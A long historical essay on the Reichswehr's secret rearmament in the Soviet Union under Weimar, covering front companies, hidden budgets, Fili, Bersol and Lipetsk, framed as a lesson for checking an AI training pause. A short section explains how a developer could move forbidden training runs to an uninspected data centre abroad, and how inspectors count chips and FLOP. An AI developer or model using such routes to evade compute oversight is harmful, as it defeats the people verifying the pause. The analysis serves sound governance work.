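# Weimar Germany's Secret Rearmament in the Soviet Union and What It Suggests for an AI Training Pause

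## What Versailles banned, who could inspect, and what an AI training pause is

Between 1922 and 1933, in the Soviet Union, the Reichswehr (the German armed forces from 1919 to 1935) secretly developed and practised with weapons that the Treaty of Versailles denied to Germany. The Junkers company built aircraft at Fili, near Moscow, and the Reichswehr ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school called Kama near Kazan and a poison-gas testing site called Tomka. For nearly half of those years Allied officers had the right to go anywhere in Germany, but this did not stop the work in Russia. Some people now want AI developers to stop training models above a certain size, or want governments to make them stop. Whoever has to check such a promise needs to know what can happen when the forbidden work moves to a country that never made it.

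### The limits

The victors of the First World War limited Germany's military in Part V of the Treaty of Versailles, which took effect on 10 January 1920. Under the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, which the State Department later annotated, Germany could keep an army of 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, to maintain order at home and guard the frontiers. It had to dissolve its General Staff, the body that had planned its wars, and could not rebuild it "in any form". Under the Office of the Historian's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)*, privates had to sign on for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five, to stop the army from building a large trained reserve by training and discharging one intake after another.

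The Allies went further on weapons. Article 171, in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, barred Germany from making or importing poison gas, tanks and armoured cars. Article 170 barred it from importing arms of any kind and from making them for foreign customers. Arms for the small permitted army could come only from factories whose location the Allies had approved, and every other site for making, storing or designing arms had to close within three months. Article 191, in the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, banned all submarines, "even for commercial purposes".

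The State Department's notes on what Germany gave up under these clauses repeat the figures that Hitler read out on 16 March 1935, the day he brought back conscription: 59 tanks, 315 submarines, and 15,714 fighters and bombers. He had reason to make the sacrifice look large, so the figures may be too high. Even so, the number of tanks is small, which means that Germany had little experience with them to preserve and still had to acquire most of it.

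Aircraft were hard to regulate because civil and military machines come out of much the same factories. Article 198, in the Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, forbade Germany any military or naval air force. The treaty also banned building aircraft of any kind, but only for six months. In practice, the Allies did not let civil production restart until May 1922, under rules they had drawn up to tell civil aircraft from military ones. A further agreement in 1926 allowed no more than 36 members of the army and navy to hold pilot's licences over the following six years. That limit helps explain why a flying school abroad looked worthwhile.

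Much of this wording is limited to German territory. Article 171 forbids the manufacture of gas "in Germany", and Article 191 does the same for submarines. German chemists who mixed and sprayed gas on a Russian test range plainly acted against the treaty's purpose, but a lawyer could argue that they had not broken its wording. Article 179, however, covered Germans who went abroad. In it, Germany agreed not to send any military, naval or air mission to a foreign country, and to take "appropriate measures" to stop its nationals from leaving to train foreign forces or to give military instruction anywhere outside Germany. A German officer who taught pilots at Lipetsk violated that article however one reads Article 171.

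The article was weak because the German government, which wanted to send the officers abroad, was also responsible for stopping them at the border. The Allies promised not to hire Germans as military instructors, though France kept its right to recruit for the Foreign Legion. Countries that had not signed the treaty were not bound by this promise. The State Department's note to the article in the Office of the Historian edition acknowledges that German officers "frequently found employment abroad in military missions", and in 1939 such missions were at work in China, Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador.

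### How far the inspectors could go

Three Allied commissions, for land, sea and air, supervised the disarmament. The most important here is the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (the Control Commission). The Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* sets out its powers, which were broad even by later standards. Inspectors could go, as often as they thought desirable, to "any point whatever in German territory". The German government had to tell them where its munitions depots and arms factories were, supply any document they judged necessary, provide labour for the demolition work and pay all the costs. The Control Commission's costs came to 21.8 million gold marks by the time it left in January 1927. At Paris the German delegation had tried to avoid these inspections and obligations by offering to accept supervision only by the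 League of Nations, but the Allies had refused.

The words "in German territory" limited where inspectors could work, so these articles did not let them follow a German engineer to Moscow. Soviet Russia had not been invited to the peace talks and was not a party to the treaty. According to Hale (1989), in *German-Soviet Military Relations in the Era of Rapallo*, Russia attracted the Reichswehr because it lay outside the Control Commission's jurisdiction, while the Commission kept obstructing the Reichswehr's attempts to evade the treaty at home.

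The Allies did have one power with no territorial limit written into it. Under Article 213, in the Office of the Historian's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, Germany had to assist any investigation that the Council of the League thought necessary. Hansard's *HC Deb 02 December 1920 vol 135 cc1427-8* (1920) records the British Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, telling the Commons that the need had not yet arisen because the commissions were already watching. But this duty also fell on Germany alone. To investigate Lipetsk, the Council would have had to ask the Soviet government, which had no obligation to help.

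### What Germany and Russia wanted from each other

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, could not keep up with modern weapons under these limits. After ten or fifteen years without tanks or aircraft, an army has nobody left who knows how to use them. *Współpraca Reichswehry i Armii Czerwonej przed 1933 rokiem* (Fudalej 2017), which draws on German military archives, dates Seeckt's serious interest in Russia to early 1920 and attributes it partly to his wish to move some of the German arms industry there, out of reach of the treaty.

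To handle the contacts he set up a secret office, Sondergruppe R ("Special Group R", for Russia). Fritz Tschunke, one of its members, wrote in 1939 only that it began around 1920 or 1921, and Fudalej suspects that such an unofficial office may never have had an exact founding date. It sat inside the Truppenamt ("Troop Office"), which did the work of the forbidden General Staff under another name. Colonel Otto Hasse ran it with a handful of officers, most of them from Seeckt's own circle. This was a very small staff for an operation of this size, which made it easier to keep secret. In 1927 the army folded the group into its regular departments, where it picked the officers who would go to Russia and handled the bases' correspondence and, later, their money, visas and tickets.

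The Soviets had lost a great deal of industry in war and revolution and wanted German help to rebuild it. The best short account of the early talks is the editor's preface to Helm Speidel's memoir, *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953). Speidel was an air officer and one of the few people who knew of the work between 1927 and 1933. Hale identifies the editor as the historian Hans Rothfels. The first secret meetings took place in Berlin in September 1921 between Hasse and the Soviet trade envoy Leonid Krasin, some of them in the private flat of Kurt von Schleicher, who later became chancellor. In February 1922 the Bolshevik Karl Radek met Seeckt himself. Radek asked for German help with the Soviet arms industry and with training Red Army officers, and hinted at a Russian attack on Poland the following spring. The Reichswehr's most immediate need was for artillery shells, which Germany could not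 make and the Allies would not sell.

Both sides had a real interest in Poland. In a 1922 memorandum, Seeckt wrote that Poland's existence was unbearable and that it must disappear, through its own weakness and through Russia, with German help. Rothfels acknowledges this but does not think Seeckt was looking for a war, since Seeckt turned down Radek's approach. Seeckt valued the possibility of an alliance, which one of his officers later described as a trump card that worked only as long as nobody played it.

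Hale and Rothfels disagree about whether the army did all this behind the government's back. Hale argues that from 1919 the Reichswehr cultivated the Soviet connection in opposition to the civilian government. Rothfels holds that the government covered the policy, and that the chancellors, defence ministers and foreign ministers of the decade before 1933 knew of its military side. The two views are closer than they look, because Hale's claim is strongest for the earliest years, and she herself writes that the officials who concluded the treaty of 1922 knew about the army's activities. From 1922 at least, the German state was breaking its word with its ministers' knowledge.

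### Rapallo and the secret annex

That treaty is the Treaty of Rapallo, which Germany and Soviet Russia signed on 16 April 1922 in an Italian resort while the other European powers were meeting at nearby Genoa. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Treaty of Rapallo* describes it as a breakthrough for "two postwar outcasts". The two states restored diplomatic relations, set terms for trade and gave up their financial and territorial claims on each other. Russia's giving up its claims mattered to Germany because the Allies had reserved Russia's right to German reparations in Article 116 of the Versailles treaty (Office of the Historian, *Section XIV.—Russia and Russian States (Art. 116 and 117)*).

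Popular accounts, and a fair number of scholarly ones, also say that Rapallo had a secret military annex. Rothfels rejected this in 1953. He found no annex and no military convention resulting from the treaty, which he regarded as the work of diplomats, although the officers' talks had prepared the ground. He admitted that his evidence was thin, because the German files of the 1920s were not yet open to him, nobody had worked through Seeckt's papers properly, and participants had destroyed most of the documents as they went along.

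Because the people involved routinely burned their files, a missing annex proves little. Better evidence that there was none is a letter Seeckt wrote to Hasse on 17 May 1922, a month after the signing, which Fudalej quotes from Manfred Zeidler's 1993 German study. Seeckt wrote that there were no political-military agreements of any kind, that he meant to seek some, and that it was in Germany's interest for others to believe they already existed. The letter was private, and Hasse ran Seeckt's Russian contacts and had been with the delegation at Genoa, so it is hard to see why Seeckt would have lied to him.

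Fudalej also traces the annex's origin. The *Daily Mail* printed a supposed text on 22 April 1922, six days after the signing, and papers across Europe copied it. On 27 April a Russian émigré newspaper in Warsaw ran a version, which the German chargé d'affaires there sent to Berlin with a covering letter. He thought Polish military circles had made it up to alarm the public and turn foreign governments against Germany. Decades later a Polish historian found the text in an East German archive and published it, noting his own doubts. Others then cited it as a real agreement of 3 April 1922 and left out the doubts. A second nonexistent agreement, a provisional one dated 11 August 1922, comes from a book by John Erickson, who cites Speidel's memoir for it, although the memoir doesn't mention it.

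Hale instead traces the forgery to a Riga newspaper at the end of April and then to the London *Times* of 6 May. She reports that it had twelve articles, under which Germany would supply arms and ammunition for 180 Red Army divisions. The *Daily Mail* date is earlier, so Fudalej's account of the origin is probably the better one. Both conclude that there was no secret accord, and Hale lists E. H. Carr, Francis Carsten, Hans Gatzke and others who agree. She names one historian who still believes in one, G. H. Mueller. Hale thinks that the army helped to bring about the open treaty because it served the army's plans, though she calls the evidence for this circumstantial. Her argument could well be true without any secret annex.

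The mistake survives partly because the treaty and the first of the Reichswehr's deals both date from 1922. The University of Notre Dame's 2021 summary of Ian Johnson's book *Faustian Bargain* describes the cooperation as "formalized in 1922" when the two nations signed at Rapallo. The treaty did open the way, but the Reichswehr's projects rested on separate deals, starting with a contract between Junkers and the Soviet Russian government in November. In April, before any factory or base existed, a forged military treaty was circulating in European newspapers, and Seeckt was content to let people believe it was real.

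### The AI training pause

Training is the stage at which a developer builds an AI model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model a little at each step. An AI training pause is a binding or voluntary commitment not to carry out training runs above a stated size or train models above a stated capability. Capability is hard to use as a limit because a developer can test for it only once a model exists. The size of a run can be fixed in advance, and is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

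Inspectors can also count chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would compute equally fast. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A run of 10^26 FLOP would keep 100,000 of them busy for about twelve days at full speed, and for something like a month in practice, since real runs get only part of the rated speed. A tenth of the chips would need ten times as long. An inspector can count the chips in a building directly, but has to reconstruct the FLOP total of a past run from logs or calculate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

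A single company can pause AI training on its own, a state can require the companies under its laws to pause, or a group of states can agree to pause by treaty, as several draft agreements propose. Each kind of pause leaves someone out, and each needs someone to check compliance, with permission to inspect the data centre where the chips run, the developer's records or the chip-maker's sales books.

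Germany accepted the Versailles limits and let inspectors in, but it carried on the forbidden work in the Soviet Union, which had not accepted the limits or admitted inspectors. A developer under an AI training pause could try the same with a data centre abroad, and inspectors would face the difficulty the Control Commission faced in the 1920s.

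## Front companies, hidden budgets and the Junkers aircraft factory near Moscow

Seeckt began by trying to move German arms firms to Russia, where they were to keep their experts in work and one day supply the German army in a war with France. The historian Ian Ona Johnson, who wrote the book *Faustian Bargain* (2021), describes the plan in his War on the Rocks article *Sowing the Wind*. Seeckt's staff set aside a large part of the army's "black funds", money they hid from the German government, to subsidise the firms. Lenin personally supervised a system of concessions, under which foreign companies took over and modernised existing plants while Soviet officials kept a close watch. The Soviets hoped for more weapons at low cost, German technology and training for hundreds of engineers.

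Most of these ventures failed, some before reaching production. Fudalej, following the German historian Rolf-Dieter Müller, counts only two private arms projects that went ahead in the early years: the Junkers aircraft plant and the Stoltzenberg company's poison-gas plant. The Red Army tested Dreyse machine guns and Auer gas masks, but joint production of them never began. Krupp received a 24-year farming concession, starting in January 1922, on more than 50,000 hectares near Salsk in the Don region. Several historians have placed a secret tank factory there, but Fudalej found no trace of one in German documents. He suspects the story may have come from a 1929 shipment in which the Germans sent six tanks to the Soviet Union falsely labeled as tractors for Krupp's farm.

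### GEFU and WIKO

Sondergruppe R had made its first deal with Junkers directly. As other projects followed, the Reichswehr wanted a front company, a registered firm whose commercial business hides who is paying and what for. On 9 August 1923 it founded the Gesellschaft zur Förderung gewerblicher Unternehmungen, or GEFU, the "company for the promotion of commercial enterprises". GEFU had offices in Berlin and Moscow. Its two main jobs, according to Rothfels's preface to Speidel, were to help build up parts of the Soviet arms industry and to get artillery shells for the Reichswehr. It was a limited company on paper, but the commander and the chief of staff of the Weapons Office, the army's procurement branch, protected it. The Soviets had a counterpart called Rusgertorg ("Russian-German trade"), which lasted only until the end of 1923.

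In June 1924 the army opened a second channel, the Moscow Centre (Zentrale Moskau), under Colonel Hermann von der Lieth-Thomsen. It had six permanent posts and represented the Truppenamt in the Soviet Union. It also passed messages between Berlin and the German sites, handled money and joined the embassy in negotiations with the Soviet authorities. Speidel writes that it carried out orders from the defence ministry and the embassy, and had to hide its links to both from outsiders.

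The company and the Centre soon quarrelled. By early 1926 GEFU's projects were going badly and the Soviet authorities did not trust it. It had also failed to keep its activities secret from the British and the French, though secrecy was much of the reason for using a company. After the two senior posts in the Weapons Office changed hands, GEFU had no protectors left. On 11 March 1926 the army ordered it dissolved from 1 April. The Moscow Centre took over its finances, its correspondence and the transport of military goods, and became the only German office that could discuss military matters with the embassy and Soviet departments.

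On 1 May 1926 the army founded the Wirtschaftskontor ("economic office"), or WIKO, to deal with GEFU's unfinished business. Rothfels dates the change to 1925, but Fudalej's date fits the dissolution order and is more likely to be right. WIKO had two departments. The cash department worked for the Truppenamt, and above all for the Moscow Centre, sending money and equipment to the German test stations in Russia. The trade department worked for the Weapons Office, placing orders, negotiating with firms and private individuals, and handling legal work.

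WIKO also signed contracts unrelated to trade. Its Moscow office was the German party to the main contract for the Kama tank school, which Fudalej dates to 9 December 1926. WIKO made this agreement, one of its most important, during the scandal that destroyed it. Three days earlier *Vorwärts*, the Social Democrats' newspaper, had revealed the shell shipments from Russia. On 28 February 1927 the Germans decided to wind WIKO up, but settling the accounts took until 1928. The successor to Sondergruppe R in the Truppenamt then took over the finances.

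GEFU had lasted less than three years and WIKO ten months. Another front company, Gela ("company for agricultural articles"), served as cover for gas trials near Moscow in 1926. After that, the army could do without a trading company because it no longer had arms factories in Russia with suppliers, customers and debts to manage. Its remaining work was at bases such as the flying school, which sold nothing and mainly needed an official in Moscow who could draw roubles and pay the bills.

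### The aircraft plant at Fili

Hugo Junkers, an engineer with a factory at Dessau, south-west of Berlin, had built the world's first all-metal aircraft during the war. The British journalist Cecil Melville wrote in *The Russian Face of Germany*, a 1932 book meant to alarm British readers, that the Reichswehr went to Junkers because no other German aircraft firm could resume large-scale production. It did so although experts knew Junkers cared far more about civil aircraft than military ones.

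Junkers and the army also had a bad history. *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany* (Byers, 2002) describes how officials, tired of his resistance to their demands, forced him in 1917 into a merger with Fokker that soon broke down. After the war, Junkers was determined to avoid such partnerships, and the officials were convinced that he put his own interests above the state's. Many of them then found work in the Reichswehr's hidden departments. But Junkers repeatedly ran out of capital and could not continue his research without state money, so he took the army's offer.

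Writers often confuse the two contracts behind the plant. The preliminary agreement that Junkers signed with Sondergruppe R on 15 March 1922 only opened the way for the company to negotiate with the Soviet Russian government, though some accounts treat it as the deal that set up the factory. Those negotiations took another eight months. The concession contract for Fili dates from 26 November 1922, and the government ratified it on 29 January 1923. The contract set a target of 300 military aircraft a year. German newspapers that Melville quotes reported that 240 of them would go to Germany, which the treaty barred from having any.

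The plant was large by Soviet standards. The aviation historian Demetrius Sobolev writes in *Junkers in the USSR* that it had 15,000 square metres of production space and more than 1,000 workers by early 1925, when the whole Soviet aircraft industry employed 5,114. Up to a third of the Soviet government's budget for developing aviation went to Junkers. Yet in the four years before Junkers handed the plant over, on 1 March 1927, the plant built only about 170 aircraft, roughly seven months' production at the planned rate. Workers assembled many of those from parts shipped from Germany. Johnson nevertheless calls Fili one of the most productive aircraft plants in the Soviet Union, which suggests that most of the others produced even less. According to the left-wing German press, the Reichswehr received none of the aircraft.

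The aircraft were also poor. The Soviet air force wanted combat types, and the two main models, the Ju-20 and the Ju-21, did not meet its specifications. Sachsenberg, one of Junkers's managers, replied that they were test machines and that the Soviets should think of them as trainers. Sobolev thinks they fell short because the firm had built only passenger aircraft since the war and had lost touch with military design. The Soviets also expected engine production, which never started. Junkers blamed long arguments over which engine to build, but Sobolev thinks the firm didn't know how to make one. By the mid-1920s the Soviet Union had bought more than 700 fighters and reconnaissance aircraft from other countries, together with engines, for 11 million roubles.

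Junkers also blamed the failure on a shortage of metal. His aircraft were made of duralumin, a light aluminium alloy, and his supplier was in the part of western Germany that French troops occupied in 1923. In a report to Paris that year, which Soviet intelligence intercepted, French officials in Germany named Junkers as the most active German aviation firm in Russia. They proposed stopping deliveries of duralumin to unoccupied Germany, since the firm's reserves were low. Although the French could not inspect the factory near Moscow, they could restrict its supply of a raw material. Sobolev accepts that Junkers had trouble with supplies that summer but rejects this as the reason for the failure. Junkers could have bought the metal abroad, as the rival German firm Dornier did, and he turned down a suggestion that he set up duralumin production in Russia.

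Sobolev puts much of the blame on where the money went. German archives show that the army gave Junkers 8 million gold marks (marks at their pre-war gold value, and so safe from inflation) to build combat aircraft in the Soviet Union. Junkers invested a little over 2 million of it there and put larger sums into Dessau, a new engine works, new air routes and branches in Turkey and Sweden. Melville gives a much higher figure, 21 million gold marks, for the total that Junkers received for the Russian venture. He relied on newspapers and politicians' public statements and may have counted other payments, so Sobolev's figure is safer. The army had trouble stopping this spending because it denied having the contract and so could hardly send auditors to check it.

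The Soviet secret police, the OGPU, suspected Junkers of sabotage. Its head, Felix Dzerzhinsky, ordered a close watch on the German concessions in December 1923, and in 1925 he wondered in writing whether it was an accident that Junkers "has done next to nothing for us". His officers then produced a file that accused the firm of espionage, smuggling and deliberately building useless aircraft. Sobolev dismisses the file as nonsense, since Hugo Junkers wanted profits and had nothing to gain from ruining his customer. But he blames the Soviet side for some of the damage, because it caused delays at customs, was slow to place new orders and bargained inflexibly over money.

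By then neither government needed the plant as it had in 1922. At the turn of 1925 and 1926 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed how to change the contract so that it would end on the best terms for the Soviet Union. The Soviets could let it end because they already had all the plans and data for the aircraft built at Fili and meant to use them to build their own metal aircraft. Germany had signed the Locarno treaties with its western neighbours in 1925, and most of the Allied limits on its civil aircraft industry ended in 1926. Early that year Herbert Fischer, who ran Sondergruppe R, wrote to Lieth-Thomsen that "for political reasons we must hold on to the Fili enterprise", but that the technical reasons mattered less than they had in 1922. He did not want to invest new capital. The Reichswehr stopped paying, and Junkers could not continue alone.

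The secrecy of the contracts made the quarrel over losses worse. According to Melville, Junkers had given up the right to take disputes to the ordinary courts, and the arbitrators were ministers appointed by the government. In 1925 the government paid him 18 million marks in compensation on condition that he give up 80 per cent of the shares in his airline, which it merged into the new Lufthansa. This did not cover his losses, and by the spring of 1926 the Dessau works was another 18 million marks in debt. The army relied on secrecy, so Junkers, who could not go to court, used the threat of exposure to press for payment. He wrote a confidential memorandum describing the secret work in detail, and copies reached members of parliament. The government agreed to pay the remaining debts, partly because of the memorandum and partly because the Western powers, who knew about the Russian plant, were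 demanding guarantees in talks on German aircraft construction.

Drawing on the experience at Fili, the Soviet state aviation trust, Aviatrust, advised the government against letting foreign concessionaires produce military goods. It argued that they used up money that Soviet industry needed, avoided training Soviet staff and would be of little use in a war. It recommended hiring foreign engineers (who could be dismissed), buying licences for good aircraft and engines, and sending Soviet specialists abroad to learn. Sobolev thinks the concession held Soviet aviation back overall, although Soviet workers learned to build in duralumin and some later ran the industry.

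State agencies forced Junkers out of his firm in the early 1930s. On 2 February 1934 the police took him from a Munich park to house arrest in the Bavarian Alps, and he died a year later.

### Bersol

The Germans tried to produce poison gas through a joint company with the Soviets instead of a concession. On 30 September 1923 GEFU helped to found Bersol, a joint-stock company that was to make several kinds of war gas at Trotsk (later Chapayevsk), a town near Samara on a tributary of the Volga. The German partner was the Stoltzenberg chemical firm. As with Fili, the plant appealed to the Reichswehr because it was outside Germany.

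The gas works on the Volga never began production. Fudalej writes that one of the early ventures bankrupted the German company involved. He must mean Stoltzenberg, since Junkers only came close to bankruptcy. In mid-1926 the Soviet leadership began looking for a profitable way out, as it had with Junkers. That autumn the factory passed to its main creditor, WIKO, a trading company that belonged to the German army in all but name. WIKO soon passed it on to the Soviets.

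Sharing ownership did not solve the problems Junkers had met at Fili. The Germans still had to build a complicated industry in a poor country through a private firm with little capital, and the Soviets again ended up with the buildings. Soviet gas production later advanced with German help, but in the way Aviatrust had recommended for aircraft. The Reichswehr helped Yakov Fishman, who ran the Soviet chemical weapons programme, hire German scientists and firms that the treaty's ban had driven underground. Johnson estimates that by 1931 Germans were managing about half of Soviet chemical weapons production, in plants the Soviet state owned.

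### The shells

Under the third contract, the Reichswehr ordered between 300,000 and 400,000 artillery shells in 1924 from Soviet state factories: the former Putilov works in Leningrad, and plants in Tula, Schlüsselburg and Zlatoust in the Urals. German firms gave technical help. According to a newspaper report that Melville quotes, Otto Gessler, the defence minister, later told a closed committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament, that very large sums had gone to Russia to pay for munitions during the worst of the inflation. The inflation peaked in 1923, so at least some of the money must have been sent before the order, which Fudalej dates to 1924.

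The deal worked because it required little of either side. The factories already made shells, so the Germans only had to pay and wait for delivery. They did not have to own anything in Russia, train a workforce or agree on a design with the Red Army. The Germans repeatedly postponed collection for political reasons, including the Locarno negotiations, so the shells did not reach Germany until 1926.

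If the shells only arrived in 1926, they came too late for the last serious Communist rising, in 1923. That would weaken Rothfels's claim that they helped to stabilise the republic. He himself admitted that nobody knew how many the army had used in street fighting.

The shell contract was the only one of the three that gave the Reichswehr forbidden supplies, and it also did the most to expose the secret. An aircraft factory near Moscow could stay hidden from the German public for years, but several hundred thousand shells had to come by ship past dockers and customs men in the Baltic ports of Stettin and Pillau. Newspapers reported the story before the end of the year.

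### The blue budget

Fili, Bersol and the shells drew on money that the army had found in the disorder of the early 1920s. The bases that followed needed a steady income, which the army got through the ordinary state budget. According to Speidel, who saw the system as a staff officer, the defence ministry moved its secret items from the budget into a separate list, the "blue budget". It defended this list before the cabinet and a few selected party representatives on the parliamentary budget committee. For the full Reichstag, it replaced the secret items with invented ones that had to look reasonable enough to survive a debate. After the Reichstag approved the total, the ministry took the secret money out again.

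Two other generals remembered this differently, describing a "black" budget that the ministry separated only after the vote. Rothfels asked Speidel and concluded that both accounts were right, since the ministry separated the money in its own planning before the vote and in practice after it.

Rothfels also lists people who knew the secret, including Finance Minister Hermann Dietrich, the senior finance officials Johannes Popitz and Count Schwerin-Krosigk, an official at the state audit office, and the budget spokesmen of the Centre Party and the Social Democrats. Dietrich became finance minister only in 1930, so the army probably told these people at different times. Johnson describes the German government as largely ignorant of the army's work in Russia when the scandal broke in 1926. That description fits the black funds of the early years better than the blue budget, which could not have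 worked without the finance ministry. The Social Democrats publicly attacked the Russian connection in 1926, and their own budget spokesman knew the secret at some point.

After the Reichstag had voted, the ministry's inspectorates for aircraft, artillery and motor vehicles each requested what their work needed and received a share of the blue budget. The Truppenamt's Russian section combined the Russian parts of these shares, added the Moscow Centre's own costs and transferred the total to Moscow. The Centre then drew roubles from the Soviet government as the bases requested them, at a fixed rate of 2.16 marks to the rouble.

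The rate stayed the same while Soviet prices and wages rose, and the bases employed hundreds of Russian workers. When the money bought less than planned, the Centre moved funds around, cut individual projects or bargained for favours, such as military fares on the state railways and fuel at cost price. Speidel says these problems never seriously damaged the work. The Soviet government also handled the foreign side of the payments, so anyone looking for money going to a German air base in Russia would have found only transfers between two governments.

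The blue budget financed the secret air programme entirely. By Speidel's figures, the programme received an average of 10 million marks a year in the decade before 1933, or about 100 million in all. About 5 million a year went on flying inside Germany: basic training and annual refresher courses at civilian flying schools, secret squadrons that flew in army exercises, and other courses. About 3 million went to the Weapons Office for research, development, testing and purchasing in both countries. The Lipetsk flying school got exactly 2 million. This excludes the first construction work at Lipetsk and the school's Dutch Fokker fighters, which special funds paid for.

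So at least half of the air money stayed in Germany, and probably a good deal more, since the army also did much of the technical work at home. Speidel was writing from memory twenty years later, and his round numbers are probably approximate. But figures for the whole secret budget, which Fudalej takes from Zeidler's study, show an even smaller Soviet share. In 1929 and 1930 the budget was about 65 million marks a year. About a tenth of it went to the Soviet Union, which was less than 1 per cent of Germany's defence spending. Rothfels's note, which draws on Speidel, calls the Russian work by far the largest of the illegal projects, but this is hard to reconcile with a tenth of the money. Zeidler's share is the more reliable figure, and Speidel, who had worked on the Russian side, may well have overestimated the size of the work there.

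The Germans did abroad only what they could not disguise at home. Students could learn to fly at a civilian school in Germany without giving inspectors grounds to object, but they could not practise air combat in a fighter there. That last stage of training took place at Lipetsk, along with the testing of armed aircraft, at fairly low cost. Fili, by contrast, had been an attempt to move a whole industry. If Melville's figures are right, the state spent up to 36 million marks on settling Junkers's debts, nearly twice what it cost to run Lipetsk for ten years, though not all of those debts came from Russia.

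### A submarine office in The Hague

The navy kept its distance from the Soviet Union, although the Soviets were willing to lend their waters for submarine exercises. Its leaders did not want to spoil relations with Britain and the United States, or with Finland, where they were working on submarines. They also remembered the sailors' mutinies of November 1918 and feared that contact with Communists would undermine discipline.

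The navy instead did its forbidden work through a commercial front in the Netherlands, a neutral democracy. In 1922 German shipyards, including Krupp's, set up a design office in The Hague called the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw ("engineering office for shipbuilding"), or IvS. It designed submarines for foreign navies, including Finland's. The treaty banned building submarines in Germany, and the Netherlands had not signed it. IvS avoided most of the problems that had ruined Junkers at Fili because it had no large factory to finance and no host government that expected a new industry in return. Its customers paid for the designs and built the boats in their own yards, so German engineers could keep up their skills on work that Dutch law treated as an ordinary export business.

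## The Lipetsk flying school, 1925–1933

The Reichswehr bought the fighters for its flying school in Russia before it had an airfield there. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. Berlin told officials and workers not to cooperate with the occupiers. The army dropped its remaining scruples about the treaty and looked for combat aircraft it could get quickly. Junkers could not deliver any from Fili before early 1924, and Ernst Heinkel had only just founded his company. That left Anthony Fokker, a Dutchman who had built some of Germany's best fighters during the war and had since moved his business back to the Netherlands.

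### A hundred Dutch fighters

Junge's *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school* gives the fullest account of the purchase. She writes that three former German officers in plain clothes called on Fokker in September 1923 and introduced themselves as unofficial representatives of the war ministry. One of them, Felix Wagenführ, was a director in the industrialist Hugo Stinnes's business empire. Another, the former test pilot Kurt Student, later became a Luftwaffe general. The three ordered 50 of Fokker's D.XI fighters and 50 of a new type, the D.XIII, with British Napier engines and German machine guns. Despite how they had introduced themselves, they told Fokker that the customer was a Stinnes subsidiary in Argentina. He suspected at once that the aircraft were for Germany, but took the order anyway. Dutch Aviation's *Fokker D.13* still lists Argentina as the official customer. According to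 Junge, Fokker received the Iron Cross, Second Class, in thanks in May 1924.

The money for the order came from the "Ruhr fund", a collection to support the passive resistance. The government called off the resistance on 26 September 1923, the same month as the order, so the army had a hundred fighters on order and no obvious use for them. The D.XIII did not fly until a year later. Junge's account suggests that the army turned to Russia partly because it needed somewhere to put the aircraft, and that a training school was the best use it could find for them.

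Only the D.XIIIs went to Lipetsk. In mid-1925 the 50 D.XIs were already paid for and packed in crates when Romania urgently wanted fighters. Fokker bought them back from Stinnes for considerably more than Stinnes had paid and passed the higher price on to Romania, which paid over 1.4 million guilders, or about 28,000 per aircraft. Fokker was charging the Soviet air force 22,500 for the same type. The proceeds from the resale helped to pay for Lipetsk.

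On 28 May 1925, according to Junge (other accounts put it a month later), the steamer *Edmund Hugo Stinnes 4* left Stettin for Leningrad with the 50 D.XIIIs in crates and several Truppenamt officers on board. The Soviet air force then took them to Lipetsk by rail. The secret was who would fly the aircraft, since the D.XIII itself was publicly known. Fokker History's *D.XIII* notes that Fokker's pilot set four world speed records with it that year, and includes photographs of 23 hulls in the Amsterdam factory and 22 fuselages waiting for a ship. The Soviet air force was also buying Fokkers for itself, with 125 D.XIs and 75 reconnaissance aircraft under one contract, so Dutch aircraft on their way to Leningrad probably surprised nobody.

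Speidel was right that the Germans ordered about 100 fighters, but only half of them reached Lipetsk, not all of them as he remembered. The Germans probably left nearer 30 D.XIIIs to the Soviets in 1933. Speidel's figure of about 50, which Junge repeats, can hardly be right, because 50 arrived in 1925 and, by Junge's own count, 43 remained in 1929, with four more years of hard flying to come and no replacements. A Soviet secret-police list of 1930 has 59, but Dutch Aviation gives only 52 for all deliveries of the type. Speidel's error is surprising because Berlin sent him to negotiate the handover.

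Speidel wrote from memory, but his editor, Rothfels, checked individual points and found them accurate. Speidel is most reliable on what he did and saw himself after 1927, such as how a course ran or how a man got across the border. He is less reliable on totals and on dates outside his own branch. For example, he puts the opening of the Kama tank school at about 1930, a year late. As a retired general describing his own service, he also had reason to present it as skilled professional work. Later accounts are a weaker check on him than they seem. Junge lists him among her sources and in places follows him almost word for word, so where the two agree, her account may not be independent evidence.

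### The agreement and the airfield

The Soviet air force first offered an airfield at Odessa, on the Black Sea, which had a mild climate and room for both seaplanes and landplanes. The German navy had planned to share it but withdrew, so the army needed only a land airfield. The Soviets then offered Lipetsk instead, a spa town of about 25,000 people some 400 kilometres south-south-east of Moscow. A Soviet officer who inspected the field, on a plateau above the town, reported in February 1924 that only a tenth of the ground was level and that tents served as hangars.

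Accounts differ on when the first Germans arrived. According to Military History Now's *Partners in Arms* (2021), German pilots trained Soviet cadets near Lipetsk from 1923. Johnson's article in War on the Rocks, which draws on Russian and German archives, dates the first invitations to 1924, and Junge writes that seven German advisers worked for the Soviet air force from the middle of that year. The later date is more likely. Speidel also dates the start of the building work to 1924.

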